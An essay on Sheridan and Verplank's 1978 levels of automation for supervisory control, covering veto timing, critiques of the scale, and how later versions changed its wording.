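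Johnson and colleagues also see a practical motive. In their reading of the 1978 report, the MIT group could not build a fully autonomous undersea machine, and intermediate levels offered some of the benefits of autonomy without one. This reading fits the group's argument for modest computer aid.

In *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, an essay on the field's history up to 1985, Sheridan (2020) also compared the operator to a manager, writing that a human supervisor has the same role towards a remote robot as towards a human subordinate. He was describing supervisory control in general, not the ten levels, but the comparison hints at where the levels came from. A manager leaves the physical work to an employee, but asks for proposals, picks one, insists on approving some actions and reads reports on the rest.

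### Dividing a decision through messages

Under direct control, the operator and the computer can divide the movements, with the operator turning the handle while the computer holds the grip force. Under supervisory control, the operator sends only occasional instructions. The computer at the arm makes all the movements, and the operator affects them only through messages. A message can carry a list of options, a choice, an approval, an order to stop or a report. Engineers can divide a decision differently by changing whether the operator or the computer provides each of these.

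The table's six elements mostly fit this inference. Requesting options, approving and telling are messages. Messages also carry the options and the selection, and when the human starts the action, he sends an order to do it. The table excludes master-slave control, as expected if it covers only a human and a computer that exchange messages.

Two things fit less well. The table has no element for an order to stop, although level 6 depends on one. It is also much narrower than the exchange between a supervisor and a subordinate, which in Sheridan's list for space telerobotics also includes goals, constraints and the machine's own concerns. The table may leave out goals because it covers only a single step, but that doesn't explain why a computer that proposes a grip can't add that its sonar image is poor.

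The framing may also come from decision theory, which treats a decision as a choice among options. Sheridan's historical essay describes how researchers on human-machine systems borrowed mathematical models from the field between 1955 and 1970. An engineer with that background might split a step into finding options, selecting one and starting it, without thinking about messages. Inagaki similarly explains that people perceive, understand, choose an action and carry it out, and that the levels concern how far a machine can support or take over the last two.

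Decision theory explains levels 1 to 4 well, where the main change is in who finds and selects the options. It is weaker at explaining the approvals, vetoes and reports that separate levels 5 to 9. The inference from messages covers both halves of the table, and the two explanations are compatible.

### The power to propose

Whoever proposes the options determines what the other party considers. Suppose a vehicle searching for a lost instrument detects eight objects on the seabed with its sonar, but has enough battery to look closely at only one. The computer shows the operator the three most promising, and he picks one to inspect.

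If the shortlist of three includes the instrument on 80 per cent of dives, and the operator recognizes it 90 per cent of the time when it does, he finds it on 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent of dives. Perfect judgement would raise that to 80 per cent, while a perfect shortlist would raise it to 90 per cent with his judgement unchanged. The operator makes the final choice, but in this example the search depends more on the shortlist than on his judgement.

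The shortlist may still be worth having. If he had to compare all eight objects in the same time, he might pick the right one on only 60 per cent of dives. But he may not know what the computer left out. If he can call up the full sonar picture, he can at least check the shortlist when it looks doubtful.

Johnson and colleagues consider a computer that may go straight from finding options to selecting one, without waiting for the human to ask. A designer might allow this just to save the human one button press, but the human would then have less influence over the selection and would no longer see the options.

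### The power to decide

An operator who selects from eight objects can send the vehicle to any of them. If the computer selects one and asks for his approval, he can only let the vehicle go to that object or keep it where it is.

He can get the wider choice back by refusing until the computer proposes the object he wants, provided the designer lets it propose another after each refusal. If the link has a 4-second round trip and he needs 5 seconds to judge each proposal, each refusal takes 9 seconds. If the object he wants is last on the computer's list, he has to refuse seven times, which takes 63 seconds. If he could see the whole list, he could name the object in one message.

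Approval also differs from selection in what happens after the supervisor decides. Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, a paper for the US Air Force, distinguishes a subordinate who recommends a plan from one who submits a plan for approval. A supervisor who receives a recommendation decides which plan to follow and who will carry it out. If the supervisor instead approves a submitted plan, the subordinate carries it out. This is roughly the difference between levels 4 and 5. Miller also lets the subordinate submit several plans for approval, so the supervisor regains some power to select.

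### The power to stop

The right to stop an action determines what happens when the operator says nothing. Levels 5 and 6 give different results only when the operator does not answer in time.

| Operator's answer | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The computer acts | The computer acts |
| No | It does not act | It does not act |
| None in time | It does not act | It acts |

Moving from level 5 to level 6 therefore reverses the default. Newer scales include the same reversal. In *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), a study of how much autonomy software developers give to AI tools, the AI decides and acts by default at the second-highest of five levels, but the developer can veto it.

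Which default is better depends on how good the proposals are and what each kind of mistake costs. Let b be the share of proposals that are bad, H the harm from carrying out a bad one, and L the loss from holding up a good one. When the operator is silent, level 5 costs (1 − b) · L on average, because it holds up the good proposals. Level 6 costs b · H, because it carries out the bad ones. Level 6 is cheaper if

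b < L / (L + H)

If a bad grip on the pipe does nine times as much harm as a delay to a good one, the computer should act when the operator is silent if it selects a bad place less than one time in ten, and wait if it does so more often. How often the operator is silent affects how much the choice of default matters, but not which default does less harm.

The formula assumes that proposals are no worse when the operator is silent than when he answers. That may be false at sea, where the same rough water can break up the sound link and make the grips less secure. If the link breaks before a notice reaches the operator, the machine waits at level 5, but at level 6 it acts because he has not replied. A designer could make the vehicle wait until the operator's computer confirms that the notice has arrived, but this would not show that the operator had read it.

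### How long must the stopping window be?

At level 6, the computer announces the action and then waits. The wait is the stopping window, and the operator can use it only if

W > τ + t_n + t_j + t_r

W is the length of the window, counted from the moment the machine sends the notice. τ is the link's round-trip delay, which includes both directions because the notice has to reach the operator and the order to stop has to come back. The other three terms are the times the operator needs to notice the message, judge the action and respond.

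Over an acoustic link to a vehicle 3,000 metres away, the round-trip delay τ is 4 seconds. If the operator has a 3-second window to stop the action, even an instant response would arrive a second too late.

His screen could easily hide this. The notice arrives after 2 seconds, when a countdown to the start of the action would show 1 second left. But an order to stop takes 2 seconds to travel back, so he would have had to send it from the ship a second before the notice arrived. To avoid misleading him, the countdown would have to run to the deadline for sending that order, and it would already be past zero when the notice appeared.

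Suppose the operator needs 1 second to notice a message, 3 to judge it and 1 to respond. Different links then require the following windows.

| Link | Round trip | Left for the operator from a 3-second window | Window he needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short cable | about 0 s | 3 s | 5 s |
| Radio to the moon | 2.6 s | 0.4 s | 7.6 s |
| Sound over 3,000 m | 4 s | none | 9 s |
| Radio to the moon through a relay satellite | 6 s | none | 11 s |

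A picture lengthens the window further, to 27 seconds in the example of the weed-covered pipe.

These figures treat the operator's times as fixed, as if an alarm always caught his attention within a second. Without an alarm, the time he takes to notice varies widely. Suppose he glances at the screen at random moments, every 10 seconds on average, and needs 4 seconds to judge and respond. With a 4-second round trip, a 20-second window leaves him 12 seconds to notice. His chance of noticing in time is 1 − e^(−12/10), or about 70 per cent. Raising it to 95 per cent would require a 38-second window. Whether he has "plenty of time" is therefore a matter of probability, and an alarm may improve his chances more than a longer window would.

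The window can also be too long. If the vehicle will hit the wellhead in 8 seconds unless it turns, a 9-second window is useless. No veto over the turn is possible then, and the designer has to choose between a machine that may turn without permission and one that might hit the wellhead.

An order to stop can still be useful after the action has begun. In Miller's version of this kind of authority, which he calls override, the supervisor can step in at any time while the subordinate carries out the plan. He mentions a possible waiting period before the start, but warns that the supervisor may be too late and that intervening may make the system unstable. Suppose the computer waits 3 seconds and then begins to close a valve, which takes 20 seconds. An operator who needs 5 seconds can get his order to the valve 9 seconds after the notice left, when it is 30 per cent closed. If the computer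 were cutting a hose, which takes a second, his order would arrive long after the cut. The operator's deadline is the moment the action becomes irreversible, which for the hose comes almost as soon as the cutting starts.

An operator who is told about an action but cannot stop it is not really at level 6. Inagaki (2016), in slides on automated driving, lists an extra level 6.5, at which the computer "executes automatically after telling the human what it is going to do". He and colleagues argued in 1998 that the usual scale was missing an important level between 6 and 7.

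The same machine can fall on either side of this line, depending on its link. If it waits 3 seconds before acting, an operator on a short cable has a brief chance to object, but an operator on the 3,000-metre sound link gets only advance notice, as at level 6.5. If it waits 1 second, the notice reaches the operator on the sound link after the action has begun. Advance notice can be useful even without a chance to object, for example to a driver who wants to brace before the car brakes.

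### Do the levels form an order?

People usually read a higher level as more automation. The argument for this reading has three premises:

1. All ten levels describe the same kind of step, so they compare like with like.
2. Each move up the table gives the computer some power or takes some from the human, and no power moves the other way.
3. The powers are all of one kind, so the levels can stand on a single line.

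The table's title limits the levels to one step, which supports the claim that they can be compared with each other. Whether they can also rate a whole system is a separate question.

As the levels rise, power almost always moves from the human to the computer, which takes over the work element by element before the human loses his say over the result. But the human doesn't always know less as he loses power. An operator who never asks for reports learns nothing at level 8. At level 9 he has less control over the reports but may know more, because the computer may warn him of a failed grip without being asked.

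Johnson and colleagues object mainly to placing the levels on a single line. They doubt that finding options is really a lower power than selecting one if the party that finds them can filter them and the other party has no other way to learn what they are. In the search for the lost instrument, for example, the shortlist mattered more than the choice.

They also see no fixed ranking between starting an action and reporting it. Which matters more depends on how critical the action is and how important the news is. Suppose oil is leaking through a valve. One computer asks for approval before closing the valve but never reports the result. Another closes the valve without asking and always reports the result. If the valve sticks, the first computer's operator believes he has stopped the leak, while the second computer's operator knows he has not. The table would place the first computer at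 level 5 and the second at level 7, but the second operator is better able to deal with the leak.

The other difficulty with the levels is that "autonomy" has two meanings. A machine is self-sufficient if it can do a job without help, as a robot vacuum cleaner can clean a room. It is self-directed if it is free from outside control. A machine at level 6 is about halfway up the scale, but Johnson and colleagues point out that it can also count as fully autonomous, since it can do all the work on the task itself, or as having no autonomy, since it works entirely under human direction.

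*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) objects that the one-dimensional list is "mind-limiting" and forces designers to trade human control against automation. It proposes separate scales for the two, so that designers can aim for high levels of both. In the MIT group's own work, for example, an arm that cancels the vehicle's drift automates more of the movement and also gives the operator better control of the hand.

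According to Miller, Sheridan's levels describe how much authority the automation has over a task but give little information about the task itself. People also use "more automation" to mean a broader task or more resources, and Miller separates these from authority with the example of an assistant who books travel. Asking the assistant to "get me to LAX on Monday" delegates a broader task than asking for a flight from a named website, plus a car and a hotel. Letting the assistant spend $5,000 instead of $100 delegates more resources. Letting the assistant book without showing anyone the itinerary delegates more authority. An assistant can have a lot of one and little of another, so a single number for all three would mean very little.

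If the task, the resources and the options stay fixed, levels 5, 6 and 7 can be ranked by the operator's power to prevent the action. At level 5 he can always prevent it, at level 6 he can prevent it only if he answers in time, and at level 7 he cannot prevent it at all. This ranking holds however useful the reports are, and the example of the drift-cancelling arm does not contradict it, because there the operator and the computer are not competing over the same decision.

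However, the distances between the levels are not fixed, so an average of level numbers would be hard to interpret. If the operator nearly always answers within the time allowed for a veto, level 6 is almost the same as level 5. If that time is zero, the operator has no more power to stop the action than at level 7.

The reply works less well for filtering, because the 1978 table combines the search for options and the choice between them in one level. A designer can give the search its own level, so that a computer that filters options without permission scores high on the search even if the operator makes the choice. But this differs from how Sheridan and Verplank wrote the table.

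It does not answer the objection about telling the operator. Levels 7, 8 and 9 all give the operator no power over the action and differ only in his right to a report. Miller's own scale of authority has the same weakness, because its top two categories, "full" and "inform", differ only in whether the subordinate has to report. That leaves shorter rankings, one for authority over the action and another for control of the reports, with no general rule for weighing one against the other.

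There is also a practical argument for a single scale, even a crude one. *You Shall Not Pass!* compared many kinds of software work and chose one ordered scale over separate levels for gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. This gave each task one number, which kept the tasks comparable. The study's five levels record who decides, who acts and who can veto, but not who reports to whom. The scale therefore does not need to rank reporting against acting, but it also cannot distinguish a tool that reports everything it did from one that reports nothing.

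### Who starts the activity?

The powers to propose, decide and stop apply once there is something to decide. Johnson and colleagues read the table as leaving the start of the activity to the human. On that reading, the table has no place for a vehicle that detects a leak nobody asked about and proposes to inspect it. Such a vehicle would fit what they describe elsewhere as mixed-initiative interaction, in which either the person or the machine can begin an exchange.

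The assumption can extend to standing orders. A vehicle that surfaces because its link has failed is following an instruction somebody gave in advance, even though nobody asked it to surface at that moment.

At level 10 the assumption holds only in part. The human may still raise the matter, but the computer decides whether to do the job at all, and might not tell the human if it declines. Even under Miller's "full" authority, a subordinate may choose how to do the task and need not report, but still has orders to "make it so". Few managers would let an employee decline a task without telling them, so the comparison with a subordinate is weakest at level 10.

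In his historical essay, Sheridan suggested that the only role left to people might eventually be to decide what is good. Whether a job is worth doing depends partly on that judgement. If an engineer has told the vehicle to hold the pipe only when the current is above a set speed, a level 10 computer that leaves the jaws open in a slower current is applying the engineer's judgement. If the computer chose the speed itself, it has also taken over part of the role that Sheridan wanted to keep for people.

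## Can the scale rate a whole system or guide a design?

The title of Sheridan and Verplank's table limits the scale to "a single elemental decisive step", but an undersea job involves many decisions. People have nevertheless used levels to rate whole machines, and designers have complained that the levels do not help them decide which level to choose.

### Five steps at five levels

Suppose a vehicle without a cable has to find a wellhead and close one of its valves. The vehicle's designers have divided each of the five steps differently between the operator and the computer.

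| Step | Level | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| Transit | 8 | The computer picks a route and follows it, and tells the operator about it only if he asks |
| Search | 6 | The computer picks the next area to scan and goes ahead unless the operator stops it in time |
| Identify | 2 | The computer marks the valves it has found, and the operator picks one and sends the vehicle to it |
| Grip | 5 | The computer picks a place on the handle and grips it if the operator approves |
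| Turn | 4 | The computer picks the direction and number of turns, and the operator starts the turning if he agrees |

The average is 5, but only the grip works as level 5 describes. The computer travels and searches without the operator's approval, and the operator starts the turning himself.

A second vehicle with transit at level 4, turning at level 8 and the other steps unchanged would have the same average, highest and lowest levels as the first. But its operator would have to start every transit himself, and the computer might turn the valve the wrong way before he knew the turning had begun.

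Weighting each step by its duration makes the comparison worse. If transit takes 40 minutes, searching 60, identifying 2, gripping 3 and turning 5, the first vehicle averages about 6.5 and the second about 5.3. The vehicle that turns valves unasked now seems less automated because turning a valve takes little time.

The average also depends on how finely the analyst divides the job, even if the vehicle stays the same. Counting the first vehicle's transit as four legs, each at level 8, raises its unweighted average from 5 to 6.1. Dividing the identification into four decisions instead, each at level 2, lowers the average from 5 to 3.9.

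Dividing a step more finely can also change its level. The operator approves where the jaws grip the handle, but the computer may choose how hard they squeeze and tell him only if he asks. Choosing where to grip is then at level 5, and choosing the force is at level 8. The word "elemental" in the title implies small steps, but whoever applies the table still has to decide where to stop dividing.

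Johnson and colleagues make a similar point about driverless vehicles in the Urban Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. A vehicle that could complete the course was fully autonomous at that task but might be far from autonomous at fetching groceries. Some of the losers could follow a road but not deal with traffic, so they would count as fully autonomous if the task were driving on an empty road, just as almost any machine would if its task were small enough.

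### Levels for aircraft and cars

People still rate whole machines. According to *Human control of AI systems*, the 1978 levels continue to influence organizations' judgments of how advanced an artificial agent is.

Several airlines tried a single scale of levels for cockpit automation, though not the 1978 table. According to a 2013 report that Jamieson and Skraaning quote in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, the airlines concluded with experience that their definitions assumed "a linear hierarchy that does not exist", and they let pilots choose whatever combination of features suited the situation.

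Pilots can turn the features on or off independently, so an autopilot, a flight director, an autothrottle and a flight management system alone give 16 combinations. A single scale requires ranking all 16, but there is no obvious reason to put an aircraft with only the autopilot on above or below one with only the autothrottle on.

Pilots need to know which functions the automation is controlling. *Automation as alien* (Sheridan, 2014) describes the crash of Asiana flight 214 at San Francisco in 2013. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle, which put the autothrottle into a mode that did not control airspeed. Neither he nor the two colleagues watching noticed the change, and the aircraft slowed and struck a seawall. A single automation level for the whole aircraft would not have shown them that no automation was controlling airspeed.

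The engineering society SAE publishes a separate scale for cars, which runs from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). Jamieson and Skraaning point out that the 2016 edition leaves out automated emergency braking. Two cars can therefore have the same SAE level even if only one can brake without the driver's approval.

Sheridan also sometimes used the levels loosely. In the same 2014 article, he wrote that tools at levels 2 to 5 were beginning to appear for air traffic controllers. A range for a family of tools is less misleading than one number for a vehicle, but readers still cannot tell from it which decisions each tool makes.

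### Which level should a designer choose?

A designer who applies the scale only to a single step, such as the grip, still has to choose a level for it. Johnson and colleagues object that the levels don't help with this choice. The designer can only build and try different versions, then compare the results.

Some engineers reached the same view. Jamieson and Skraaning describe a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, where a speaker said that a technical group had been reviewing the 1978 levels and a later scale for five or six meetings. He asked whether anyone present found levels of automation useful, and nobody said yes. When Jamieson asked him to confirm this, he replied that levels were not "fit for purpose" for designing drilling automation. This is an anecdote about one audience, but its members had tried to use the levels.

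Experiments have not given designers a dependable rule either. A 2014 review by Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 studies of how the degree of automation affects people's work, but only four used anyone other than students. Jamieson and Skraaning compared those four with their own experiment on licensed nuclear plant operators, using a measure of how routine performance changes with the degree of automation. It runs from −1, where performance always falls as automation rises, to 1, where it always rises. One study scored −0.8, one scored 1, and the other three scored 0.

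Five studies are too few to show that the level makes no difference, and Jamieson and Skraaning had doubts about the ranking method they took from the review. They accept that the review may support useful predictions for simple work. But a designer could not tell from the five results whether raising the level in a complex control room would help or hurt.

Sharing a task between human and computer is not always a safe compromise. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports an experiment in which performance was significantly worse when people and the computer generated options jointly than when either did so alone. Automating the selection of options lowered people's workload and improved their awareness of the situation, but improved performance only slightly. The effect of automation depended on which part of the task the computer took over and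 on what the experimenters measured.

### Sheridan's reply

In *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan acknowledges the complaint but says design guidance "was never intended in the original paper". The 1978 report's abstract supports him. It describes a review of undersea work that discusses the relative roles of people and computers, and does not offer a method for choosing between levels.

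But the reply does not cover his later work. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offered "an objective basis" for deciding which functions to automate and how far. So, at least after 2000, people who expected levels to guide design were expecting what Sheridan and his co-authors had said they could do. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, still defended the approach and argued that simplifying some parts of the model and elaborating others could answer some of the doubts about its use in design.

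Even in the 2000 paper, designers choose a level mostly by criteria that are not part of the scale. The designer picks a level, considers how people would perform with it, and then considers the reliability of the automation and the consequences of bad decisions.

The wellhead example shows why this outside information is necessary. A computer should act on the operator's silence only if the share of its proposals that are bad is below L / (L + H), where L is the loss from delaying a good action and H is the harm from a bad one. Suppose delaying a good action loses 10 minutes of work, and about 5 per cent of the computer's proposals are bad.

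- On a test valve, a mistake costs 50 minutes. The threshold is 10/60, or about 17 per cent, so the computer should act on silence, as at level 6.
- On the main production valve, a mistake costs 24 hours. The threshold is 10/1,450, or about 0.7 per cent, so the computer should wait for approval, as at level 5.

The computer, the arm and the step are the same, but the better level is different. A reader could not have learned this from the table, because it contains no error rates or costs.

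Brooks and Sheridan also had a rule for dividing work in SUPERMAN, based on the task. The operator handled the unpredictable parts, and the computer handled the well-defined ones. This rule gives a designer a starting point for dividing the work, whereas the levels describe the options.

### "Taken more seriously than were expected"

Sheridan was surprised by the scale's success. Johnson and colleagues quote his remark that people had taken the published level descriptions "more seriously than were expected", which they cite to page 206 of his 2000 paper *Function Allocation: Algorithm, Alchemy or Apostasy?*. They suggest that he may have been reacting to researchers applying a table for one step to all the activity of complex systems, though the remark as they quote it doesn't include a reason.

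It fits the rest of the paper, though. Three pages earlier, Sheridan wrote that Fitts's list was never meant to be the equivalent of the Ten Commandments for dividing work between people and machines.

Sheridan had already asked whether any such list could settle the question, in a debate he organized and chaired in 1997. *Can The Allocation of Function Between Humans and Machines Ever be Done* (Sheridan, Hancock and colleagues, 1998) summarizes the debate. Two speakers argued that nobody could ever divide functions rationally, and two argued against them. Sheridan later came close to the sceptics' view. In a comment quoted in EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, he argued that a science of dividing functions may be unachievable, and that designing large systems will remain mostly a matter of "experience, art, and iterative trial and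 error".

### Who can change the level?

A designer who has chosen a level for the grip still has to decide whether that level can change during the job. In *Adaptive Automation, Level of Automation, Allocation Authority, Supervisory Control, and Adaptive Control*, Sheridan (2011) set out to separate several easily confused ideas. The level of automation describes how the human and the computer divide the work. In adaptive automation, that division changes as conditions change. Allocation authority is the power to decide the division.

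Adaptive control is an older engineering term for a controller that adjusts itself to the process. For example, the vehicle's arm might use more motor power when it picks up a heavy tool. This adjustment need not change the operator's part in any decision.

Sheridan's 2014 article also distinguishes adaptive automation, which responds by itself to something it measures, such as altitude or traffic, from adaptable automation, in which a person has to change the setting. Automation in aviation was almost entirely adaptable at the time.

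Suppose two undersea vehicles both grip objects at level 5, where the computer needs the operator's approval to act. Only the operator can change the level on the first vehicle, but the computer on the second switches to level 7 whenever it judges that he is overloaded. The two behave identically on a quiet dive, but when three alarms sound at once, the second starts gripping without approval, when the operator is least able to check the results. Level 5 therefore guarantees him the right to approve an action only if the computer cannot change the level.

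Changing the level is itself a decision, so it can have its own level on the 1978 scale. If the computer proposes a move to level 7 and waits for approval, that decision is at level 5. If it makes the change unless the operator objects within 20 seconds, the decision is at level 6. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) describes adaptable systems in which the computer suggests several options and the person chooses, as at level 2 or 3. It also cites a 2022 review by Calhoun, which found that people tend to prefer adaptable to adaptive automation.

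An adaptive system might still be useful when the operator has no time to reply. Sheridan thought automation could then take control to gain time, but he doubted that designers could measure workload quickly and reliably or work out how long the computer should wait. *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation* adds that even a credible measurement does not necessarily identify a person's mental state, predict harm or justify stepping in. For example, an operator's heart rate may be high because he has just run up the stairs.

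### Three ways to be more automated

Engineers can also make a vehicle more automated without changing its level on any existing decision. Miller used the travel assistant to separate what he called abstraction (the breadth of the task), aggregation (the resources) and authority.

More abstraction, aggregation or authority could each improve the valve-closing vehicle separately. With more abstraction, the operator could order it to "close the valve on the third wellhead" without first ordering the transit separately. With more aggregation, the computer could use a second arm or call up another vehicle. With more authority, it could grip the handle without the operator's approval. Only the change in authority moves the grip up the 1978 table. A computer that plans the whole job but submits every grip for approval is still at level 5 for the grip.

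Miller sets the automation's authority separately for each part of a job. In his example, a drone has to fly over a target and photograph it. The automation needs approval to get a drone into the air, can fly it to the target without reporting, and can only recommend how to take the photograph. Miller also sets authority separately for each resource, so the automation might use its own company's drone freely but have to ask before using the battalion's.

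Sheridan's levels belong under authority, but they do not cover all of it. In Miller's "monitor" category, the person makes the plan and the automation only criticizes it or suggests improvements. The 1978 table has no equivalent, because its computer finds options or selects one but never comments on the human's choice. Such comments could help an operator who picks the wrong valve.

### What the levels are good for

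For a single decision, the levels give designers a list of arrangements they might otherwise overlook, such as letting the operator object to an action instead of requiring the operator to approve it. Designers can then test these arrangements against each other, though they still have to choose the measure of success. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) takes a similar approach with its own levels, treating each as a version of the design, defined by the actions the automation can control, and comparing the versions in a formal model.

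The levels can also express a limit on one kind of decision. Miller's example is a military rule that a human must always approve the release of a weapon. An undersea company could similarly require that the computer never operate above level 5 when turning a production valve. An inspector could check this by withholding approval and seeing whether the valve moves.

A requirement that the whole vehicle "operate at level 5" would be much weaker. A builder could claim to meet it with the second vehicle, whose levels average 5 and whose computer turns the valve without human approval.

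## How did the scale become a standard reference while its wording changed?

At least three versions of the scale circulate under Sheridan and Verplank's names, and the same number can mean different things in each. A company that limits a production valve to level 5 therefore also has to specify which version it means. People most often reprint the ten short lines from the 2000 paper by Parasuraman and colleagues, not the 1978 table.

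### Three versions side by side

Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, reprints the list from the 2000 paper and correctly credits it to page 287. PetroWiki, an online encyclopaedia for the oil industry, has an eight-level list labelled as Sheridan and Verplank's scale "(revised)". Both lists appear below next to the 1978 table, in condensed form.

| Level | 1978 table | 2000 list | PetroWiki's revised list |
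|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human does the job up to handing it over for the computer to carry out | Computer offers no assistance | Human does everything except the machine's actual operation |
| 2 | Computer finds the options | Computer offers a complete set of options | Human asks for options and selects one |
| 3 | Computer also suggests one, which the human need not follow | Computer narrows them down to a few | Computer suggests options |
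| 4 | Computer selects an action, and the human may or may not do it | Computer suggests one | Computer suggests options and proposes one |
| 5 | Computer acts if the human approves | Same | Same |
| 6 | Computer informs the human in plenty of time to stop it | Computer allows a restricted time to veto | Computer acts unless the human disapproves |
| 7 | Computer acts and always tells the human | Same | Computer acts and informs the human |
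| 8 | Computer tells the human only if asked | Same | Computer does everything autonomously |
| 9 | Computer tells the human if it decides he should know | Same | – |
| 10 | Computer decides whether to do the job, and whether to tell the human | Computer decides everything and acts autonomously, ignoring the human | – |

At level 1 of the 1978 table, the computer still carries out the human's decision. At level 1 of the 2000 list, the human makes all the decisions and takes all the actions, which is manual control. A master-slave arm therefore fits level 1 of the 2000 list but falls outside the 1978 table.

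Levels 2 to 4 changed more. In the 1978 table, the computer adds something at each level, first the options, then a suggestion, then a selection. In the 2000 list, it leaves the human less to choose from at each level, first all the options, then a few, then one. An operator searching for a lost instrument at level 3 might see eight sonar marks with one highlighted under the 1978 wording, but only three marks under the 2000 wording. If the computer has left out the instrument, he cannot choose it. An advantage of the 2000 wording is that it makes this filtering explicit, whereas the 1978 table has no separate level for a computer that leaves options out.

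### From "plenty of time" to a "restricted time"

At level 6, "plenty of time to stop it" became "a restricted time to veto". Under the new wording, the human still has some time to intervene, but it is limited and no longer has to be enough.

On the sound link, the operator at the pipe needs 27 seconds to see the weed and stop the grip. If the computer waits only 15 seconds, he has 3 seconds to look at the picture and decide. That is not plenty of time, but it satisfies level 6 of the 2000 list, which requires a restricted time to veto.

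The new wording has some merit because it also covers the many machines that cannot wait as long as a person would like. But a safety rule that permits level 6 gives much weaker protection under the 2000 wording, and weaker still under PetroWiki's version, which does not mention time.

### "Ignoring the human"

The phrase "ignoring the human" was added later. At level 10 of the 1978 scale, the computer may still report to the human, whereas in the 2000 list it ignores him. "Ignoring" could also mean that the computer refuses his orders, which is not part of the 1978 description.

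The new wording had appeared by 2000 but may be older. Sheridan (1992) brought together three decades of work from the MIT laboratory in *Telerobotics, Automation and Human Supervisory Control*, and he may well have shortened the levels there. Inagaki's level 6.5 also opens with the same words, "executes automatically", as level 7 of the 2000 list. If he and his colleagues already used that phrasing when they proposed the extra level in 1998, they were adding to a list with the shortened wording that was already in print.

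### One machine, several numbers

Because of these changes, the same machine can rate higher on one list than on another. Here are five versions of the undersea vehicle, rated on each list.

| What the computer does | 1978 | 2000 | PetroWiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds eight objects and shows the operator three | 2 | 3 | 2 if he asked, 3 if not |
| Shows all eight and recommends one | 3 | 2 or 4 | 4 |
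| Announces a grip and waits 15 seconds, when the operator needs 27 | Between 6 and 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Grips, and reports only if asked | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Decides whether to grip at all, and reports if it decides the operator should know | 10 | 9 | 8 |

The last row is the clearest case. Its computer exactly fits the 1978 table's description of level 10, but it belongs at level 9 of the 2000 list because it sometimes informs the operator. A rule against anything above level 9 would therefore ban this computer under the 1978 table and allow it under the 2000 list.

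The three lists also differ in the row where each has an 8. Level 8 is the top of the scale on PetroWiki's list, but on the other two the operator can still get a report at that level by asking for one.

The Aerospace Corporation's *Key Issues in Human Systems Integration* (2020), slides from a workshop on spacecraft ground systems, presents two successive lists of automation levels. The first has ten levels, attributed to Sheridan and Verplank. The second, headed "simplified", has eight unnumbered entries and no source. A computer that reports only if asked is eighth on the first list and seventh on the second, and the human's veto moves from sixth place to fifth. A reader who looks up a level number from the first list in the second can therefore get the wrong arrangement.

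The first list is a paraphrase of the 1978 scale. At its level 10, the computer acts and then decides whether to tell the human anything. In the 1978 wording, the computer also decided whether to do the job.

### Why the short list spread

Limited access to the original report probably played a part at first. The 1978 table was in a laboratory report, which readers before the web had to order or find in a library. The Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's Data Library keeps a file of Sheridan and Verplank's report in a series that includes papers on the submersibles Alvin and Jason. Anyone outside undersea engineering would have had little reason to look there.

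This cannot explain the more recent errors, because the US National Technical Reports Library now offers Sheridan and Verplank's report as a PDF. One PetroWiki page links to a copy of the report but gives a list that differs from the one in it.

The layout has also helped make the scale a standard reference. The 2000 list has one column and ten lines, so it fits on a slide or in a textbook box, unlike the original three-page table, but it no longer shows what the human does at each level.

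The short list also came with a broader theory. Parasuraman and colleagues divided the work that a machine can take over into four stages:

1. **Information acquisition:** sensing and recording data.
2. **Information analysis:** drawing inferences from the data.
3. **Decision and action selection:** choosing among the alternatives.
4. **Action implementation:** carrying out the choice.

Each stage can have its own degree of automation. In the search for the lost instrument, the computer might run the sonar by itself, estimate which echoes are metal, leave the choice of object to the operator, and then drive the vehicle there. Engineers who studied cockpits or control rooms instead of undersea arms could also use the four stages.

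The ten levels cover only part of this theory. Their title in 2000, "Levels of automation of decision and action selection", refers to the third stage. A person can approve or veto a choice, but it is less clear what vetoing the registration of a sonar echo would mean.

The new title also dropped the 1978 restriction to "a single elemental decisive step". A decision stage can cover a single choice or all the choices in a mission. Readers who knew only the 2000 list therefore had less warning against using the levels to rate a whole vehicle.

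By May 2017 the 2000 paper had 2,211 citations, about three times as many as the 1978 report, which implies roughly 740 for the report. The paper had been out for 17 years and the report for nearly 39, so the paper averaged about 130 citations a year and the report about 19. This gap somewhat exaggerates the difference in influence, because researchers publish far more papers now than they did in the 1980s. We also can't tell from the counts which wording the citing authors used, or whether they had read either source.

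### Errors of attribution

The most common mistake is to attribute the 2000 wording to Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 table. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, calls his table the "Sheridan-Verplank levels" but includes the restricted veto and the phrase "ignoring the human", which come from the 2000 version. He also cites the 2000 paper, so a careful reader can trace the wording, but a reader who copies only the heading will credit Sheridan and Verplank with words that are not in their table.

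Sheridan also describes the four stages as a refinement that "critics suggested", and cites the 2000 paper for it. He co-wrote that paper with two others, so he was revising his own scale.

Copying introduces smaller changes. At level 1, the human "must make all decisions and actions" in Gawron's reprint but must "take" them in Shneiderman's. Shneiderman also begins every line with "The computer", which makes each level look like a complete definition. In Gawron's reprint, most of the lines are fragments that continue from the level below. Level 5 reads "executes that suggestion", and the suggestion appears only in level 4. Both reprints put level 10 at the top, so someone reading Gawron's from the top down reaches each fragment before the line it continues.

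Other writers credit the 1978 report with too much. A 2015 engineering psychology textbook describes the ten levels as part of a proposal for the concept of supervisory control, but Ferrell and Sheridan had used that term in 1967. The textbook also misspells Verplank's name as "Verplanck". PetroWiki makes the same mistake once but spells the name correctly elsewhere on the page.

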